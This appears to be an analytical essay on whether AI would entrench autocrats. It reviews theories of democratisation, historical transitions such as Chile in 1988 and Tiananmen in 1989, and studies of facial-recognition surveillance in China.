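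Suppose a party values being in office at 100, being a legal opposition at 40, and being overthrown at 0. If it allows elections now, it has a 70% chance of winning, so elections are worth 82. If it holds on to power, it has a 25% chance of being overthrown, so holding on is worth 75, and the party should allow elections. If it waits until its chance of winning has fallen to 30%, elections are worth only 58, and it will probably hold on until somebody removes it.

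AI would mostly shift this calculation against concession, though this is again an inference, since Slater and Wong were writing about parties without AI. If AI cut the risk of overthrow to 1%, holding on would be worth 99, and even a party with a 90% chance of winning would have no selfish reason to hold an election. Losing might also become more frightening. If the winner would inherit the surveillance system, the party might value opposition at 10 instead of 40. That would reduce the value of elections to 73, and the party would hold on even at the old risk of overthrow.

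It therefore takes a warning as well as strength to make these parties concede. A ruler with AI could be strong and never get a warning, or could get one and know that it would have no consequences. He might still allow elections if he wanted something that only a fair win could bring, such as the respect of other democracies or a settled succession. No one knows how much he would risk for those things. Losing office would be less dangerous for him if independent courts controlled the AI.

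### Quarrels among the powerful

A ruler who is safe from the crowd may still be threatened by other powerful people. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that democracy owed more to the newly rich than to the poor. Industry and trade enriched people whom the old landed elite kept out of government. The newly rich feared that the king would take their profits, so they wanted courts, a parliament and limits on his power. Ansell and Samuels find that countries were more likely to become democratic when land was more equally owned and incomes were less equal. The income finding counts against theories in which the rich fear poor voters, because unequal incomes should make the rich more afraid. It fits Ansell and Samuels's argument if widening income gaps are a sign that a new class is getting rich.

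The obvious candidates for a new class today are the people who own and run AI companies. On this theory they would press a ruler for legal protection, and they might get it as long as he needed their engineers. Other people probably would not benefit. The middle-class Republicans who took power in France in 1848 did not want all men to have the vote, and gave way only because workers in the streets of Paris demanded it. If nobody could mount such protests, the owners of AI might win better courts for commercial disputes and leave elections unchanged.

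They might also be too dependent on the ruler to demand anything. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, is one of the few scholars of dictatorship to apply his own theory to AI. He points out that Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission that oversees China's science and technology, while the state disciplines the more independent entrepreneurs and promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities. If these firms produce a new elite whose success depends on Xi, he will need the old one less. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

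Kaire's earlier findings also suggest that a strong old elite isn't necessarily good for citizens. About half of the autocracies that opened up their economies became more repressive afterwards. He argues that party officials and generals feared new rivals from business and the opposition, and that leaders who could not risk a coup cracked down on outsiders to reassure them. If AI creates new fortunes in a country with strong generals, the generals might demand a similar crackdown.

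Other theories explain how divided elites might want more voters, and one by the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico requires no threat. Imagine a Victorian town where 1,000 householders elect the council, which has £10,000 to spend. A sewer would be worth £12 to each of them. But a politician can win by promising £20 to each of 500 householders and relying on one more vote from a friend. The other householders get almost nothing. Before the election, a householder who doesn't know whether he will be among the 500 can expect about £10, so he would rather have the sewer. If 5,000 people could vote, the same money split among a majority would come to only £4 each, and the politician who promised the sewer would win. The householders could therefore be better off if they let their poorer neighbours vote.

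This probably happened in a few places, but Treisman finds that the evidence fits it in only 1–2% of the cases he studied. It also seems unlikely to apply to a ruler with AI. His supporters might be just as tired of bribery and favouritism, but they would see software that tracked every payment as a safer remedy than giving several million more people the vote.

Parties have also widened the vote to try to beat each other. Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader, opposed one reform bill in 1866 and got a more radical one through in 1867. If he was trying to win votes, he failed, since his party lost the election the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson think he was limiting the damage from a reform that both parties already regarded as inevitable. If several factions shared control of a country's AI, one that was losing might similarly appeal to the public, but this would help only if votes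 still affected who held power. A faction without control of the police drones could not enforce an election result, even if a larger electorate supported it, and a faction that had control would not need the extra votes.

A deadlock between rival groups looks more promising. In some countries, two groups fought for years without either winning, and both eventually accepted elections as a way to stop. Of the theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately, this one fits the most cases in Treisman's study, between 12% and 24%. It doesn't require either group to fear the poor. If the army, the party and the big companies each had AI systems that the others could not defeat, they might prefer elections to a permanent stand-off. But they might just as easily divide the country among themselves, and an agreement to hold elections would last only as long as the balance of power did.

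### Rulers who never meant to give up power

Treisman doubts that democracy usually comes about the way all of these theories describe, with somebody in power deciding that it is the better choice. He examined 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that count as a move to democracy by at least one of eight definitions. For each, he summarized historians' accounts, judged whether any of the deliberate-choice theories could explain the episode, and judged separately whether a serious mistake by the rulers had contributed.

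At least one of the deliberate-choice theories probably fits in 22–39% of cases, depending on the definition of democracy. Mistakes probably contributed in 67–85%. These categories overlap because a ruler can choose reform and also make mistakes. Treisman counts it as a mistake when a ruler passed up an option that was better given the real odds, even if the ruler reasoned well from bad information.

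Many of the mistakes came from overconfidence. Louis-Philippe of France underestimated his opponents in 1848 until it was too late to compromise or fight. Augusto Pinochet of Chile called a vote he expected to win, and Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina started a war expecting victory. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions to strengthen the Soviet system, but they weakened it. Concessions that got out of control like this contributed to 8–12% of cases. In another 7–12%, the ruling group promoted someone who turned out to favour democracy, as happened in Spain after the death of Francisco Franco.

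Von Knebel, however, cites research suggesting that most transitions came from rulers or from their cooperation with opponents, and that such transitions were less likely to be reversed. Some of the disagreement may come from how transitions are classified. For example, a general who loses a war and then negotiates the terms of an election has cooperated with the opposition, but only after making a serious mistake.

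Treisman acknowledges that he looked only at cases where democracy arrived, so he cannot say how often similar mistakes did a ruler no harm. Hindsight also makes mistakes easy to find, because historians look for what a fallen ruler did wrong, and it can be hard to tell whether acting differently would have saved him. But even if the true share of mistakes is well below 67%, mistakes would still matter about as much as deliberate choice.

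It is encouraging that democracy can arrive without rulers becoming generous or even frightened, but AI could prevent many of the errors on Treisman's list. Software that read everyone's messages could have shown Pinochet that he was going to lose, and a good adviser could have told Galtieri the same. If a regime has a 2% chance of a fatal blunder each year, its chance of making one within thirty years is about 45%. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.2%, the thirty-year figure falls to 6%, and it would take three hundred years to reach 45%. AI might also introduce new mistakes, for example if a ruler trusted a forecast that his own officials had learned to manipulate.

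A blunder brings down a ruler only when other people can take advantage of it. Pinochet's defeat in the 1988 plebiscite split the ruling elite, and Galtieri's colleagues abandoned him after the Falklands War. If Pinochet had been guarded by machines that obeyed only him, he could have lost the vote and stayed in power.

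## Historical cases of rulers who gave up power or refused

Pinochet tried to stay in power after he lost the 1988 vote on extending his rule. The other leaders of his junta refused to help, and seventeen months after the vote he handed the presidency to an elected successor. Chile is one of eight well-known cases since 1975 in which authoritarian rulers had to choose between sharing power and holding on to it. In Chile, Spain, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the rulers ended up under rules that could remove them. The Soviet leadership tried to reform its system, and the attempt destroyed it. China's leaders sent the army against protesters. Myanmar's generals shared power for ten years and then took it back.

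### Chile, 1988–90

Pinochet had ruled since leading a coup in September 1973. His 1980 constitution concentrated power further, according to ADST's *Chile's 1988 Plebiscite and the End of Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2014), but it also provided for a plebiscite in 1988, in which Chileans would vote yes or no on the junta's only candidate. A yes would give him another eight years, and a no would lead to a competitive election the following year. The vote was eight years away, so Pinochet probably felt he was giving up little by promising it.

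By 1988 Pinochet had lived through years of street protests and an attempt on his life, but the economy was growing and he expected to win that year's vote. His opponents had only recently agreed to take part, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that they were still arguing about it a year before the vote. Treisman cites evidence that Pinochet's advisers wanted an honest count, because a fraudulent election had disgraced Ferdinand Marcos, the dictator of the Philippines, two years earlier.

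Pinochet became less confident as polls began to favour the no vote. In declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a CIA informant quoted him as saying, "I am not leaving, no matter what." The documents describe a plan by his close supporters to stage riots, declare a state of emergency and cancel the vote. A senior officer indirectly passed word of the plot to election monitors, and American and British officials warned the Chilean military not to go ahead. On voting day, according to the informant, the police refused an order to lift their cordon against demonstrators in the capital, and the chaos Pinochet needed to cancel the vote did not occur.

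By the night of the plebiscite, the junta consisted of the heads of the navy, the air force and the national police, along with a general who represented the army. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* reports that the government cut all four off from the official results that evening, so they had to rely on the "no" campaign's count. Around one in the morning they went to the presidential palace. On his way in, Fernando Matthei, the air force commander, told reporters that the "no" seemed to have won, in order to limit Pinochet's options.

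At the meeting, Pinochet had a document ready for the junta to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of using the armed forces to seize the capital. The interior minister argued that 43% of the vote was really a win. Matthei said he would never agree, because Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. The head of the police and the army's own representative also refused.

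The American report comes from an informant and is marked as not finally evaluated, so the exact words may be wrong. But according to Treisman, other junta members later gave the same basic account, in which Pinochet asked for emergency powers and they turned him down because they blamed him for the crisis. They also had less to lose than he did. The constitution would leave the armed forces with most of their privileges under an elected president, and a second coup might have ended those privileges and started a civil conflict.

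Matthei gained his seat because the junta had expelled his predecessor, Gustavo Leigh, in 1978, as Lumen Learning's *The Chilean Constitution of 1988* recounts. Leigh had quarrelled with Pinochet. So even a dictator who could remove one independent air force commander could not be sure of the next one's support ten years later.

The no won by 54.7% to 43%. In December 1989 Patricio Aylwin, the opposition's candidate, won the presidency with 55%, and he took office the following March. Pinochet had expected to be president until 1997. He kept command of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life. Nine other senators were also unelected, and the voting system favoured the right, so his supporters could block most changes to the constitution for years. (These protections worked only at home, as he found when British police arrested him in London in 1998.)

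### Taiwan, 1986–96

Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), gave up power more slowly and much less dramatically. It had retreated to the island in 1949 after losing China's civil war and ruled under martial law. Legislators elected on the mainland in the late 1940s kept their seats for more than forty years, on the grounds that new elections there were impossible.

When the publisher Lei Chen and his colleagues tried to found an opposition party in 1960, Taiwan's government arrested him and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison (Ketagalan Media, 2017). In September 1986 another group of dissidents founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which was also illegal, but President Chiang Ching-kuo told his security officials not to arrest them. In October he told the *Washington Post* that he would lift martial law, and he did so in July 1987.

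The party was under more pressure in 1986 than in 1960, although Taiwan was not close to a revolution. A chronology from Queen's University lists the loss of Taiwan's seat at the United Nations in 1971, the American embassy's move to Beijing in 1979, and a crackdown on protesters in Kaohsiung, also in 1979, which united the opposition. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons, and Congress was angry that Taiwan's military intelligence had been involved in the murder of a Taiwanese-American writer in California in 1984. The government, which called itself "Free China", also looked worse as the Philippines and then South Korea became more democratic.

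The party also had good reason to think it would win. It had decades of fast growth to its credit, and its businesses made it one of the richest parties in the world, which fits the account in Slater and Wong's *The Strength to Concede* (2013). Michael Miller, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), argues more generally that rulers are most likely to democratise when doing so would shift the least power, either because they are already weak or because they expect to be strong afterwards.

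For a while the votes bore the party out:

| Election | Kuomintang | Democratic Progressive Party |
|---|---|---|
| National Assembly, 1991 | 71% | 24% |
| Legislature, 1992 | 53% | 31% |
| President, 1996 | 54% | 21% |
| President, 2000 | 23% | 39% |

The KMT had a warning in December 1989, when its share of the vote fell to 59%, from around 70% or more in earlier elections. The result shocked its leaders, but they did not call off the reforms. The party lost the presidency in 2000, largely because one of its own leaders ran as an independent and took 37%. Sullivan notes in *Taiwan 2016 elections are not about China* that the DPP candidate won that three-way race with only a minority of the vote. The KMT won the presidency back after eight years in opposition.

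It is harder to say whether the party chose this. Chiang made the first decisions almost alone, and he died in January 1988. The Wilson Quarterly's *Taiwan* describes small steps under Chiang and faster reform under his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Lee was born in Taiwan, while his main rivals in the party came from families that had fled the mainland. Elections gave him support that those rivals could not match, and when students occupied a square in Taipei in March 1990 to demand reform, he promised them most of what they wanted. Treisman counts Lee as an agent who proved keener on democracy than the men who promoted him had realised. Furious veterans expelled him from the party after his term. Slater and Wong's account can also be right, since the party judged its voters correctly even though it misjudged Lee, its chairman.

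Nobody knows what Chiang would have done if he had expected to lose.

### South Korea and South Africa

In South Korea the government conceded within three weeks of the start of mass protests, and fear played a much larger part. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had seized power in 1979–80, planned to hand the presidency to his friend Roh Tae-woo through an electoral college they controlled. In June 1987 hundreds of thousands of people protested, and office workers joined the students. Chun prepared to use troops, but President Reagan sent him a letter urging restraint, some officers were reluctant to act, and Seoul was due to host the Olympics the following year. On 29 June Roh announced he would accept a direct election.

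Roh Tae-woo won South Korea's presidential election in December 1987 with 36.6% of the vote. The two main opposition leaders, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, got 28% and 27%, and either would probably have beaten him if the other had stood aside. Roh's side had reason to hope for this split, since the two Kims were old rivals.

Scholars disagree about which motive mattered more. *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia* (Denney 2013) applies Slater and Wong's argument to South Korea, while Treisman lists the country as a probable case of rulers giving people the vote to prevent a revolution. The protests forced the government to decide that June, and the divided opposition made elections look tolerable. Chun and Roh expected to retire in safety, but in 1996 a court convicted both of them over the 1979 coup and the killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. They spent about two years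 in prison before they were pardoned.

South Africa's white government could not expect to win a fair election, because about three-quarters of the population was black. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC) on 2 February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela nine days later. A township uprising had begun in 1984, foreign banks had stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the United States had imposed sanctions in 1986. De Klerk also thought the ANC had become less dangerous. In the speech announcing its legalisation, he pointed to the collapse of Eastern Europe's economies as a warning to anyone who wanted the same system in Africa.

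De Klerk expected his National Party to keep a permanent share of power, with something close to a veto for the white minority. In March 1992 he asked white voters whether to go on with the talks, and 69% said yes. He had to settle for a deal that gave parties with enough votes seats in the cabinet for five years, let white civil servants keep their jobs for a time, and protected property in the new constitution. In April 1994 the ANC won 62.6% of the vote and the National Party 20.4%, just enough to make de Klerk a deputy president. He left the government two years later, and his party dissolved in 2005 after its vote collapsed.

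De Klerk misjudged his party's future, but it isn't clear that he had a better option. Most white South Africans kept their houses, farms and savings, which they might have lost in a civil war. Treisman rates only South Africa as a very probable case of rulers sharing power to prevent a revolution.

### Spain and the Soviet Union

Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, thought he had made his regime safe after his death. He had chosen Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state and filled the official bodies with hardliners. "Everything is tied up, and well tied," he said. He died in November 1975. The following July, the new king appointed Adolfo Suárez, a career official of the regime, as prime minister. Treisman reports that Franco had noticed Suárez's dangerous ambition but let him rise.

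Spain's prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, got the Franco regime's parliament to abolish itself. In November 1976 its members voted by 425 to 59 for a law that set up free elections, and 94% of voters approved it in a referendum. Strikes were spreading, and businesspeople wanted Spain to join the European Community, which did not admit dictatorships. Many members of parliament had also come to believe, with Suárez's encouragement, that they could have careers in the new system.

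Some of Franco's heirs judged Spain's transition to democracy far better than he had. In June 1977 Suárez's new centre party won the election with 34%, ahead of the Socialists with 29%. The party of Franco's more loyal ministers got only 8%. The king kept his throne, and the officers and judges kept their posts under an amnesty. Suárez had led the generals to believe that he would not legalise the Communists, but he then did so. In February 1981 some officers tried to reverse the transition by taking parliament hostage, but they failed after the king ordered the army to stay loyal.

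The Soviet leadership made a similar choice in March 1985, when it picked Mikhail Gorbachev to revive a stagnant country. He faced hardly any threat from the public. The economy was failing and the arms race was expensive, but the party could probably have carried on for years. Treisman concludes from Gorbachev's memoirs that Gorbachev wanted a humane socialism, with a stronger Communist Party leading the country within its existing borders.

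In March 1989 the Soviet Union held its first competitive elections in about seventy years. Most of the winners were party members, but voters defeated dozens of local party chiefs, including a few who ran unopposed and lost because people crossed out their names. The republics then began to elect their own leaders, and in June 1991 Boris Yeltsin won the Russian presidency with 57% of the vote. That August the head of the KGB, the defence minister and others tried to take over. They had tanks in Moscow, but special forces officers refused to storm the building where Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed in three days. In December about 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, resigned on 25 December.

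Gorbachev kept a pension and his freedom, but the Communist Party lost its monopoly on power and its property, and the Soviet Union dissolved. When a journalist asked him in 2011 whether he had made mistakes, he listed five. His former colleagues thought they had been wrong to trust him for so long. Vitaly Vorotnikov, who had served with him in the Politburo, wrote: "We believed in Gorbachev for a very, very long time." But many officials benefited from the collapse. In Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, the local party chiefs became presidents and stayed in power for decades.

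### China and Myanmar

China's leaders watched Gorbachev's reforms closely, and he was in Beijing during the protests of 1989. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square after the April death of Hu Yaobang, a reformer whom the party had forced out. At the protests' height, about a million people joined the students in Beijing, and demonstrations spread to hundreds of other cities.

The decision belonged to Deng Xiaoping, who was 84 and held no government office but chaired the commission that controlled the army. The party's top committee was split. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, opposed martial law and wrote in a memoir that he refused to be the leader who sent the army against students. Deng went ahead without him. Crowds blocked the first troops on 20 May. Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the main armies near Beijing, refused to lead his men into the city, so the authorities arrested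 him and put others in charge. On the night of 3 June the troops shot their way to the square, killing at least several hundred people and perhaps a few thousand.

Foreign governments imposed sanctions only afterwards, and most soon lifted them. Deng intended the party to keep all its power, and it did. Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. On 9 June Deng told his commanders that the storm was bound to come, and that it was better to face it while so many party veterans were still alive. Given his aim of keeping the party in power, he probably had a point, because the veterans had fought a civil war and had a personal authority over generals that later leaders would lack.

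Poland's Communists held a partly free election on the day Chinese soldiers reached Tiananmen Square. The opposition went on to win 99 of the 100 seats in the new senate.

Myanmar's generals tried to get the benefits of opening up without that risk. They had ruled in one form or another since 1962, and had crushed protests led by monks in 2007. Their constitution passed in 2008 with an official 92% of the vote, in a referendum held days after a catastrophic cyclone. It gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any important amendment, which needed more than three-quarters of the votes. The army also chose the ministers of defence, the interior and border affairs. In an emergency, its commander could take over the government.

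Myanmar's ruling general, Than Shwe, retired in 2011 in favour of a former general, Thein Sein, who freed political prisoners and relaxed censorship. Western countries lifted most of their sanctions, and Myanmar became less dependent on China, as many officers had wanted. In the election of November 2015, the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, the army's best-known opponent, won about 57% of the vote and nearly 80% of the elected seats. The army's party got 28% of the vote. The army let her party govern because the party had no control over the army's budget, commanders or ministries.

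In November 2020 Aung San Suu Kyi's party won by even more, 396 seats to 33. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire within months. He claimed fraud, and on 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was to meet, soldiers arrested her and the president. Only a president could declare an emergency, so the army-nominated vice-president became acting president and declared one the same morning.

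The generals had twice overestimated their party, but they had planned for that. Their worse mistake was expecting people to submit as they had before. Within a year the army was fighting a civil war, and it later lost control of much of the country. The army had never really given up power, since it let others run only part of the government and kept the means to take that part back.

### Sulla, Diocletian and Washington

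A ruler can leave office without changing how the country is governed, and this distinction matters for the three famous resignations that people often mention when they hope rulers will step down.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla conquered Rome with his own army, had thousands of his enemies killed and made himself dictator with no time limit in 82 BC. A few years later he resigned and retired to the country, where he died in 78 BC. He had rewritten the laws to strengthen the Senate, and he seems to have believed in them. But politicians undid some of the most important within ten years, and thirty years after his retirement Julius Caesar marched on Rome, much as Sulla had.

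The emperor Diocletian retired in AD 305, in poor health, and made his co-emperor retire as well. Power passed to the two deputies they had prepared, who ruled just as absolutely, so their subjects had no more say than before. The new emperors and their rivals soon went to war with one another, and one of them kept Diocletian's daughter in exile despite his requests to free her.

George Washington gave up command of the army in 1783 and declined a third term as president in 1796. No law stopped him from running again, and he would very likely have won. But Americans could already have voted him out, and Congress controlled the army's money, so he was confirming an order that limited him rather than creating one. A better test came in 1801, when John Adams lost an election to his bitter rival Thomas Jefferson and went home. (Most adults in the country, including all enslaved people and nearly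 all women, had no vote in the matter.)

Of the three men, only Washington left behind rules that could remove his successor.

### How often autocracies end in democracy

Rulers give up power less often than these eight modern countries suggest. Seven of the eight moved towards elections, at least for a time, but people write books about Spain and South Africa because what happened there was remarkable. Few books cover a dictator who considered an election and decided against it. China and Myanmar are included for contrast. A different set of eight would give a different impression, and no set chosen this way could show how often rulers give up power.

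Fuller lists help somewhat. The *ARTT Users Manual* (2017), a guide to one dataset, counts 91 transitions to democracy in 74 countries between 1970 and 2004, so the famous ones are a small part of the total. But lists of transitions leave out rulers who refused to give up power. Treisman's list includes Myanmar in 2015 but not China in 1989. The data from Geddes and colleagues are more useful because they cover autocracies whether or not they became democracies.

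Half of those autocratic regimes lasted less than about fourteen years. If the risk of breakdown had been the same every year, a typical regime would have had about a 5% chance of ending in any given year. Fewer than half of the endings led to democracy, so the yearly chance of a democratic ending would have been about 2%. Regimes that fell after the Cold War were more likely to give way to democracy. Since 1990, about two-thirds of the dominant-party regimes that fell have done so, as have about half of those run by one man.

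When a regime ended because insiders changed the rules or lost an election, democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the time. After coups, uprisings, invasions and other endings by force, it followed less than one time in five. Geddes and colleagues warn that the difference may reflect the kinds of countries where force was necessary, rather than the force itself.

Of the regimes run by one man that ended, more than 80% fell to force of some kind. Their leaders had good reason to resist, since only 36% of them escaped exile, prison and death even when a democracy replaced them, compared with 80% of leaders from dominant parties. A ruler who used AI to free himself from his party and his generals would turn his regime into this kind, and would also protect it against the coups and uprisings that have ended most such regimes. The historical rate of 2% a year would then be too optimistic,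 although nobody can say by how much.

### Which conditions recur

The table compares the eight cases. Its entries are judgements about complicated events, and a historian of any of these countries would want to dispute the row on that country.

| Case | Threat from below | Split among insiders | Foreign pressure | Expected electoral strength | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain 1975–78 | Strikes, Basque violence | Reformers against hardliners | Moderate | Good for reformers, who won | Monarchy, careers, amnesty |
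| Taiwan 1986–96 | Growing but limited | Lee against the old guard | Moderate, from the US | High, and correct until 2000 | Few, but the party kept its wealth |
| South Korea 1987 | Very strong | Some reluctant officers | Strong, from the US | Fair if the opposition split | None that held |
| Chile 1988–90 | Protests, then the vote | Decisive | Strong, from the US | High, and wrong | Extensive |
| South Africa 1990–94 | Strong | White hardliners against de Klerk | Strong | A large minority | Cabinet seats, jobs, property |
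| Soviet Union 1985–91 | Weak at first | Deep by 1991 | Arms race, debt | High, and wrong | Almost none |
| China 1989 | Very strong | Deep, but Deng won | Weak | Never tested | None offered |
| Myanmar 2011–21 | Crushed in 2007 | Slight | Moderate | Too high, twice | The army's own veto and soldiers |

The size of the protests does not explain which rulers conceded and which refused. Protesters in China won nothing, though their protests were among the largest in these countries, while Taiwan's small opposition won nearly everything it wanted over ten years. Most cases involved foreign pressure, but it usually worked through people inside the country. American warnings to Chile, for example, would have had little effect if the junta had been willing to ignore them.

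A change of leader is more common than either. Six of the eight countries had a new ruler, or were about to get one, when the opening began or sped up. Only Pinochet and Deng were long-established rulers with no successor taking over, and both wanted to stay in control. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but Treisman found a similar pattern in another article. Economic development tended to lead to democracy only after a dictator had left. Reformist leaders either democratised or lost power fairly quickly, so long-serving reformers are rare. AI that helped rulers stay healthy, beat their rivals and control their succession would therefore reduce the number of openings, even if rulers never used it to fire on anyone.

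Several rulers who gave up power also hoped to win elections, whether or not that hope was justified. AI might not change this motive, since a party as popular as the KMT would still be popular.

Insiders' refusal to go along is probably the condition that AI threatens most directly. It protected the result in Chile and stopped the coup in Moscow, but it failed in Beijing, where a general and the head of the party both refused, because Deng had about two weeks to find other commanders in a large army. Pinochet needed the navy, the air force and the police before morning, and he could not replace their commanders in time.

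With AI, a ruler might not need two weeks, because if one system declined an order, technicians could load a copy of another that would carry it out. He could also hide a lost vote from his colleagues for longer than Pinochet did. Pinochet's colleagues knew the true result only because the opposition had counted the votes itself. But much would depend on who controlled the machines. If Matthei had run the air force's drones on systems that only his own officers could change, he would have been as hard to bypass as he was in 1988. If every service had bought its drones from one supplier, and the president had held the master password, the president could have launched the air force's drones despite Matthei's refusal.

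## How far AI can replace the people a ruler depends on

A president who controlled every drone in the country would still need someone to tell him who is plotting, officials to run the tax office and the courts, armed men to enforce his orders, technicians to keep the equipment working, and workers to produce what the state depends on. In 2026, AI helps with all of this, but very unevenly, and it can do most of a job without reducing the ruler's dependence on anyone. For example, if software drafts every arrest warrant but a judge still has to sign it, the ruler needs the judge as much as before.

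### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Surveillance used to require many people. When East Germany collapsed, its secret police had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 citizens. Facial-recognition software compares a face on camera with photographs on file, so a few officers can follow someone across a city without a large network of informers.

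In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial-recognition software helps local governments in China keep order. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, which gave them 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats of action such as a boycott. To measure purchases, they searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

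Police bought more of the software after unrest. If a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had about 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in one quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the increase looks like a response to it.

A booming city might have both more disputes and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people from protesting on a given day, whatever the city's budget. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people elsewhere in China were also protesting. Police bought more AI after weather-driven unrest too. The main estimate from this method is almost twice the simple one, but it depends partly on how the algorithm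 divides the data. Across 100 runs, the typical result was only slightly above the simple estimate.

It is harder to find out whether the software worked. Prefectures with a lot of police AI tend to be the ones that had a lot of unrest, so a direct comparison could make the software look useless or harmful. Beraja and colleagues tested whether the kind of weather that usually increases unrest did so less where police already owned more AI. Suppose such weather normally adds eight incidents in a quarter. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation (a measure of how much prefectures typically vary) higher, it would add about six. If police had also bought surveillance cameras, it would add about four. Cameras without the software had no clear effect. Neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how modern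 and well run a city is.

A year after buying AI, police departments also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI reduces the number of people a state needs to control its citizens.

Firms also benefited from supplying the tools of repression. In the two years after its first police contract in a restive area, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half, and many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so when one government buys this technology because it fears protest, other autocrats may get better tools too.

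Unlike the weather, software purchases in the study were not random, so a prefecture that bought more software may also have jailed more organisers. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that past unrest, police hiring or officials' career ambitions explained the result, but they could not check every possible explanation. In the basic calculation, a result this large would turn up by chance about one time in twenty. If surveillance also made local journalists more careful, reported unrest could fall while real unrest did not, although censors have generally tolerated news of local disputes.

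The method is also best at detecting effects on people who were not very determined. A camera might deter someone who would stay home because of thunder, but probably not someone prepared to face tanks. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a ruler who uses surveillance software must choose between two kinds of mistake. If the software flags people on slight suspicion, it will flag many innocent people, who may start to resent him. If it flags people only on strong suspicion, it will miss real opponents, and he will feel safer than he is.

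False alarms are a problem because dangerous opponents are rare. Suppose software scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies each person correctly 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the list, which makes the software pointless, or they can visit 10,000 homes and turn many of the people there against them.

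Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that no amount of computing power can change this. Software that was right 99.99% of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for a police force to check. A second test of the 10,000 would also help, if it did not repeat the first test's mistakes. AI that can read years of someone's messages could do some of the checking that human analysts do now.

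Some governments also don't mind punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked 2017 bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant detention camps, and arrested another 706. No uprising followed. Most of these people belonged to a minority with few allies elsewhere in the country, and Xinjiang had an enormous number of police.

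False alarms are riskier when they affect the majority. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government announced that it would greatly relax the rules. But these events are only weak evidence about AI errors, because the main grievance was the lockdowns and the Henan officials had deliberately misused a digital system.

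Opponents also adapt. Many of the demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, so censorship software had no forbidden words to detect. People in Hong Kong hid from cameras behind umbrellas and masks, and some Russian activists have painted their faces to confuse facial recognition. Software trained on last year's slang and meeting places becomes outdated, and the police may not notice that it needs retraining.

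AI is much better at recognising a known person than at picking out a future rebel from millions of strangers. This may help reconcile the two studies. A worker who has joined one protest over unpaid wages is in the police files, so facial recognition can deter him from joining another. A nationwide protest, however, brings out people with no record. Recognition also helps police identify protesters afterwards, and in China they detained some of the people who had held up blank paper, even as the government gave in on lockdowns.

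### Bad data from frightened people

A ruler's software learns from people who know he is watching, so they praise him in public and complain in private. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. If 30% of people support the ruler but 90% say they do, software trained on what they say will predict little unrest. Preference falsification can make a regime look stable until just before it falls, because each unhappy person thinks few others agree.

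Officials distort the data too, much as Soviet factory managers did. Mayors may leave out a riot if they are judged on stability, or invent suspects if they are judged on vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that companies selling surveillance systems tend to exaggerate how reliable the systems are. The resulting data can be worse than an ordinary bad report, because a number from a computer looks more trustworthy than a mayor's word.

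AI could help a central government check a mayor's claims against electricity use, phone traffic or satellite pictures, which are harder for him to fake. These checks would show fairly reliably whether a factory is running, but less reliably whether its workers would defend the government against an attack, since the workers may not know themselves.

### Offices, upkeep and production

In government offices, AI can weaken an official's power to refuse before it replaces him. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state AI systems, including the one in Xinjiang, facial-recognition vans in Britain and Russia's Sfera. It finds that human checks often failed because the people using the systems did not carry them out properly, and that this kind of problem occurred in both democracies and autocracies. A clerk who approves whatever the system suggests still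 has his job and could refuse, but because he never does, he constrains a ruler little more than if he had been replaced.

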